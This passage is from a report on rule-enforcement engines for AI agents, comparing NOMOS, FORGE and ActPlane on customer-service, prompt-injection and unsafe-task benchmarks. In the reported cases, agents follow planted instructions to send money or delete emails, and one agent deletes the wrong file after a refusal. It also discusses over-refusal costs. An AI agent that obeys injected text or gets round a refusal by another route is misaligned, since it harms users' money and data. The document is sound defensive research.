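Records of a policy's text can also miss changes in what the policy does. Suppose a policy requires the agent to hide sensitive fields, and someone reclassifies a supplier's prices as ordinary data. The agent may now disclose the prices, even though the policy's text is the same and its recorded author hasn't touched it. Lee and Lee tested 90 edits specified in advance, six of which only reclassified a field. All six changed what the policy allowed, but a filter that looked for risky changes in the policy's text passed them all. Lee and Lee propose treating the reclassification of a field as writing policy and requiring the same approval, but they haven't yet built the registry this needs.

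The person named in a record may not be the person whose judgement the organisation relies on. *The Authority Resolution Framework* (2026) describes a hypothetical company that configures an agent to approve discounts according to the company's documented roles. In practice, staff take these decisions to someone with no formal authority in the system. The agent would follow the documented policy perfectly and leave out the person who knows when a discount makes sense. Whether that is a fault depends on whether the informal arrangement reflected good judgement or was a way around the company's controls, which can't be determined from the record.

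A complete record does not make a rule a good one. Armesto and Kolb, who propose writing an agent's intent into structured documents, use "authorised" to mean only that an action complies with an explicit policy, and they add that the policy may be unjustified or incomplete. If the company lets outsiders see the record, a supplier whose invoice the engine rejects can use it to find out which rule blocked the invoice and whom to ask about that rule.

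Omitted rules leave the least evidence. If the accounts agent pays the same invoice twice, the log will contain a permission that applied correctly, with its source sentence and the director's approval. It won't contain an entry for a rule against duplicate payments, because nobody wrote that rule.

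## What enforced rules do to an agent's safety and usefulness

An agent may change its plans when an engine refuses an action, so comparing a rule with its author's intent doesn't show how well the rule works in use. That requires measuring how many forbidden actions still happen and how many tasks the agent still finishes. Three teams have run such tests, each on its own system. Yu and colleagues, from the company Corners, tested NOMOS, which compiles a written policy into rules. Palumbo and colleagues, mostly at American universities, tested FORGE, whose rules can depend on what influenced an action. Zheng and colleagues, from several universities and Alibaba, tested ActPlane, which enforces rules inside the operating system.

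### Serving customers under a written policy

Yu and colleagues had an agent, Gemma 4 26B, attempt τ²-Bench's 50 airline tasks five times each and its 114 retail tasks four times each, with and without NOMOS. They counted violations using a separate set of handwritten rules to avoid judging NOMOS by its own rules.

| | Airline, no engine | Airline, NOMOS | Retail, no engine | Retail, NOMOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
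| Attempted changes that reached the company's records | 353 | 116 | 611 | 582 |
| Share of those that broke policy | 66.3% | 2.6% | 30.8% | 6.9% |
| The same, on the looser reading | 36.8% | 2.6% | 13.6% | 5.3% |
| Tasks finished | 39.2% | 47.6% | 52.4% | 50.2% |
| Tasks finished with no violation | 32.4% | 47.6% | 41.0% | 47.8% |
| The same, on the looser reading | 35.6% | 47.6% | 47.1% | 47.8% |

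Both policies require the customer's "yes" before a change, which can be read strictly (every change needs its own "yes") or loosely (one "yes" covers all the changes the agent has just announced). NOMOS greatly reduces violations on either reading, but whether the retailer is better off overall depends on which one is used. The share of retail tasks finished without a violation rises by 6.8 points on the strict reading and by only 0.7 points on the looser one, an increase that chance could easily explain.

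The small fall in finished retail tasks could also be due to chance. The rise in finished airline tasks, from 39.2% to 47.6%, isn't statistically significant by itself, but the agent became significantly more likely to finish the same task two, three or four times in a row.

Part of the airline gain came from the agent doing less. Yu and colleagues also ran the airline tasks with Llama 3.3 70B, and the same rules raised its success rate from 22.8% to 46.8%. The engine allowed only 28 attempted changes across 250 conversations. The agent succeeded in 117 of those conversations, at least 89 of them without changing anything. Airline customers in this benchmark often ask for things the policy forbids, such as cancelling a ticket that doesn't qualify, and the correct result is to leave the booking alone. Blocking every change would also have protected the records in those 89 conversations. The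 retail result is better evidence that rules can reduce violations without stopping work, because the agent still made almost as many changes as before.

Palumbo and colleagues tested FORGE on the same two domains with Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Averaged over the three models, success rose from 74.7% to 81.5% for the airline and from 86.3% to 87.4% for the retailer. The airline gain was largest for GPT-5.2 (63.0% to 77.5%), while Gemini fell from 82.5% to 81.0%. Almost all of the improvement was in tasks where FORGE refused something. For the airline, success rose from 38.6% to 69.7% on those tasks and stayed at 84.8% on the others.

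### What the agent does after a refusal

Blocking an action can raise task success by preventing a forbidden change to the company's records that might have made the task fail. The engine also identifies the rule the agent broke, so the agent can plan again. Among attempts that included a refusal under FORGE, 52 of 68 for the airline and 108 of 131 for the retailer still succeeded.

Palumbo and colleagues demonstrate the process with the coding agent in VS Code Copilot Chat. The agent wrote a search feature with a security flaw that would let visitors tamper with the database, then tried to publish the code. FORGE blocked the attempt and returned a message that the latest edits needed a security scan, along with the name of the tool to use. The agent ran the scan, which found the flaw. It then fixed the code, passed the required scans and published.

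Zheng and colleagues measured how much the explanation contributes. They took 38 rules from real projects' instruction files and used a model to generate five coding sessions for each rule, three that broke it and two that complied. Another agent then continued each session under one of five systems. A judge model decided whether the agent corrected the violation or, in a compliant session, whether the system wrongly interfered.

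| System | Violations corrected, of 114 | Compliant sessions wrongly disrupted, of 76 |
|---|---|---|
| Model that judges each tool call | 44 | 28 |
| FIDES, which tracks the flow of data between tool calls | 41 | 24 |
| Text patterns matched against tool calls | 38 | 28 |
| ActPlane without explanations | 27 | 1 |
| ActPlane | 86 | 18 |

ActPlane resolved about twice as many violations as the three rival methods, mainly because it also detects what happens inside programs the agent runs. Zheng and colleagues report an improvement of up to 3.2 times, but that figure compares ActPlane with its own engine when the engine gives no reason for a refusal. Without reasons, the engine detected almost as many violations (86, compared with 88), but the agent then complied in only 31.4% of those cases, compared with 97.7% when it was given reasons.

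When ActPlane explained its refusals, it also wrongly disrupted 18 compliant sessions, compared with only one when it didn't. Zheng and colleagues attribute 17 of the 18 to rules that were too broad. An agent is presumably more likely to follow a mistaken rule when the refusal includes a reason.

Planning again after a refusal can also go wrong. In one NOMOS run, the user asked the agent to delete file 11. The engine refused, and the agent deleted file 1 instead. The rule allowed this because the number 1 appeared elsewhere in the user's request, as a list number.

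### Attacks and harmful requests

AgentDojo's prompt injection tests don't include written policies, so Yu and colleagues wrote a one-page security policy for each of the four suites and compiled the policies with NOMOS.

| Suite | Successful attacks, no engine | Successful attacks, NOMOS | Ordinary tasks finished, no engine | Ordinary tasks finished, NOMOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 46.5% | 0.0% | 79.2% | 70.8% |
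| Chat | 70.5% | 0.0% | 90.5% | 14.3% |
| Travel | 10.0% | 3.6% | 75.0% | 70.0% |
| Office | 7.3% | 0.0% | 87.5% | 65.0% |

The banking result holds even when the agent falls for the attack. The agent tried to make the attacker's call in 122 of 288 attack runs, and NOMOS refused every time. The 3.6% for travel is five runs out of 140. In four of them, the attacker only wanted the agent to recommend a hotel in its reply, so there was no tool call to block. The fifth was the unwanted calendar event described earlier, which NOMOS allowed because the compiled rule was weaker than the sentence it came from.

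Palumbo and colleagues ran GPT-4o on the same benchmark, with the user's request repeated after each batch of tool results as a basic defence. Adding FORGE reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 14.1% to 0.9%, but it reduced the share of ordinary tasks the agent finished from 83.7% to 62.5%. They also tried a stricter policy that refuses any consequential action once the agent has read untrusted text. This gave no clear gain in safety, with 0.6% of attacks succeeding, and the agent finished only 33.2% of its ordinary tasks, little more than half as many as with FORGE.

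The danger can also come from the user's request. Zheng and colleagues used OpenAgentSafety, a set of 361 workplace and personal-assistant tasks that can't be completed without doing something unsafe, such as leaking passwords or altering financial records. A model read each task description and wrote rules before the agent started. Without ActPlane, the agent did something unsafe in 106 tasks. ActPlane stopped 78 of these, or 74%. It also intervened in 16% of the tasks that the agent had handled safely without it. The test provides little evidence about usefulness, because the agent can't finish any of the tasks safely. It also favours rules written for each task, since the description often names the dangerous action.

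### The payee named only in the bill

Enforced rules reduce an agent's usefulness most when a legitimate task depends on information the agent must find by reading. In one AgentDojo banking task, the user asks the agent to pay the bill in a file called `bill-december-2023.txt`. The agent opens the file, finds the payee's account number and proposes a payment. The user gave only a file name, and the account has never paid this payee, so NOMOS's rule about known recipients blocks the payment.

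The same rule decides three payments that the agent might propose during this task:

| Recipient | Named by the user | In the account's history | Engine's decision | What the user wants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The payee in the genuine bill | no | no | deny | pay |
| An attacker whose account number is in a planted instruction | no | no | deny | don't pay |
| A friend the user paid last month, whom a planted instruction tells the agent to pay | no | yes | allow | don't pay |

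The first row is an example of over-refusal and the third of over-permission. The first two rows match on every fact the rule tests, so no change to how the rule combines those facts can allow the genuine bill and refuse the attacker. The engine needs another fact, such as whether the account number is on a list of approved suppliers. Someone would have to maintain that list, and attackers would try to get onto it.

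Alternatively, the agent could show the user the account number and ask them to confirm it. If the user typed it back, the rule would allow the payment. AgentDojo's tasks consist of a single instruction with nobody available to answer, so its scores probably overstate the loss of usefulness. But a user who copies the number without checking it would also authorise a payment to an attacker's account.

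With NOMOS, the agent finished its task in 34 of the 48 ordinary banking runs, down from 38 without it. NOMOS made only three refusals in those runs, two of them of this bill payment, and the rest of the gap came from runs in which it refused nothing, so the banking loss may be partly chance. The much larger loss in the chat suite is not due to chance, because the agent there often has to open links it finds in messages, and attackers' links also arrive in messages.

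This also explains why agents recover less often from refusals in AgentDojo. With FORGE, only 36 of the 151 ordinary runs with a refusal (24%) succeeded, compared with about 80% in the customer-service tests. A refused customer-service agent can often look up the missing record or ask the customer, but an AgentDojo agent usually has nothing else to try when the refused action is the task itself.

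Some of the lost tasks can be recovered when the user's request contains a test that software can apply. If a user asks an agent to delete the largest file, the agent can get the file's name only from a listing. FORGE works out from the listing which file is largest and allows the agent to delete only that one. This wouldn't help with the bill, because whoever wrote it also chose the account number.

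### What the scores leave out

Most of these tests measure compliance with a policy that someone has already encoded, so a rule that misstates the intent can still score well if the marking rules contain the same mistake. This happened with NOMOS's ban on cabin upgrades for basic economy passengers.

An omission has the same effect. If both the enforced rules and the marking rules omit a clause, breaking it doesn't affect the score. Yu and colleagues first marked the retail runs with nine rules and found that 3.3% of changes under NOMOS broke policy. A review by another model then found two clauses that those rules didn't cover properly, one on where refunds may go and one on exchanging an item for itself. Adding two marking rules raised the measured violation rate for the same runs to 6.9%. Other gaps may remain, because NOMOS's compiler produced candidate rules from only six of the airline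 policy's eight sections and eight of the retail policy's 12.

Task success doesn't reliably show whether an agent followed the policy, because the benchmark mostly checks the final state of the company's records. Palumbo and colleagues searched the retail runs without FORGE for cases where the agent looked up products before verifying the customer, which the policy forbids. They found 17, of which 13 had received full marks.

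Attack scores can likewise miss real harm. With Llama 3.3 70B as the agent, AgentDojo scored every banking attack against NOMOS as a failure. But in 11 of the 140 runs, the agent followed a planted instruction to send money and paid someone already in the account's history instead of the attacker. These payments totaled $41,250. In eight office runs, the agent deleted 37 of the user's emails on an attacker's orders, but the score didn't count this because the attacker didn't achieve the final goal. Scores can also exaggerate harm. AgentDojo recorded 10.5% of the chat attacks on Llama as successes even though NOMOS had blocked every harmful call, because AgentDojo counts attempts as successes for one type of attack.

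A rule can also agree with every recorded example and still fail on a new one. Palumbo and colleagues had a model translate the airline policy five times, and revised each version until it matched a judge model's decisions on recorded sessions. One version then failed all five attempts at a new task in which the customer was entitled to cancel. It required a particular kind of reason for every cancellation, but the policy requires one only when the customer relies on travel insurance. The recorded sessions contained three attempted cancellations, and the judge considered all three violations, so a rule that refused every cancellation would have matched those decisions.

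Finally, agents can reach a forbidden result by a route that the rule doesn't name.

### Weighing the two kinds of error

A wrongly allowed payment may be gone for good, while someone can usually make a wrongly refused one later. But harmless requests are far more common than harmful ones, so small refusals can add up to more than a rare disaster. Let *p* be the share of an agent's runs that would do harm without rules, *H* the cost of that harm, *f* the share of harmless runs that the rules wrongly stop, and *B* the cost of stopping one. If the rules catch every harmful run, they are worth having when

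*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *f* × *B*

Suppose the rules wrongly stop 5% of harmless runs, about the rate Sistla and colleagues found for Tether. If one run in a thousand would do harm, that harm must be about 50 times as bad as a wrongful stop for the rules to be worth enforcing. If one run in a hundred would do harm, it need be only about five times as bad.

For an agent that pays invoices, either condition may be easy to meet. A stolen payment can cost thousands of dollars, while a delayed one may require only an apology. For an agent that summarises articles in a team chat, harm may be much less likely and much less serious, and the rules might block most of the agent's work.

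The calculation assumes that people don't change the rules. But people complain when the rules block too much and often don't notice when the rules allow too much, so an organisation that edits its rules only in response to complaints will tend to make them more permissive.

Yu and colleagues made a change of this kind themselves. The first version of their banking policy required the user to confirm changes separately. Nobody was there to confirm in ordinary AgentDojo runs, so the clause stopped the agent from finishing tasks. They replaced that clause with a requirement that the user must have asked for the change. The compiled check counts any payment to a known payee as requested, which is why it allowed the $41,250 in payments. The stricter clause would probably have blocked those payments, along with many that users wanted.

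People may also abandon a rule, as Mondl and colleagues warned. These benchmarks can't measure this, because nobody in them has a deadline or permission to change the rules. Working around a rule, as Colorado's benefits staff did by entering false data, can do more damage than switching it off, because every other rule that uses the same data may then run on false information.
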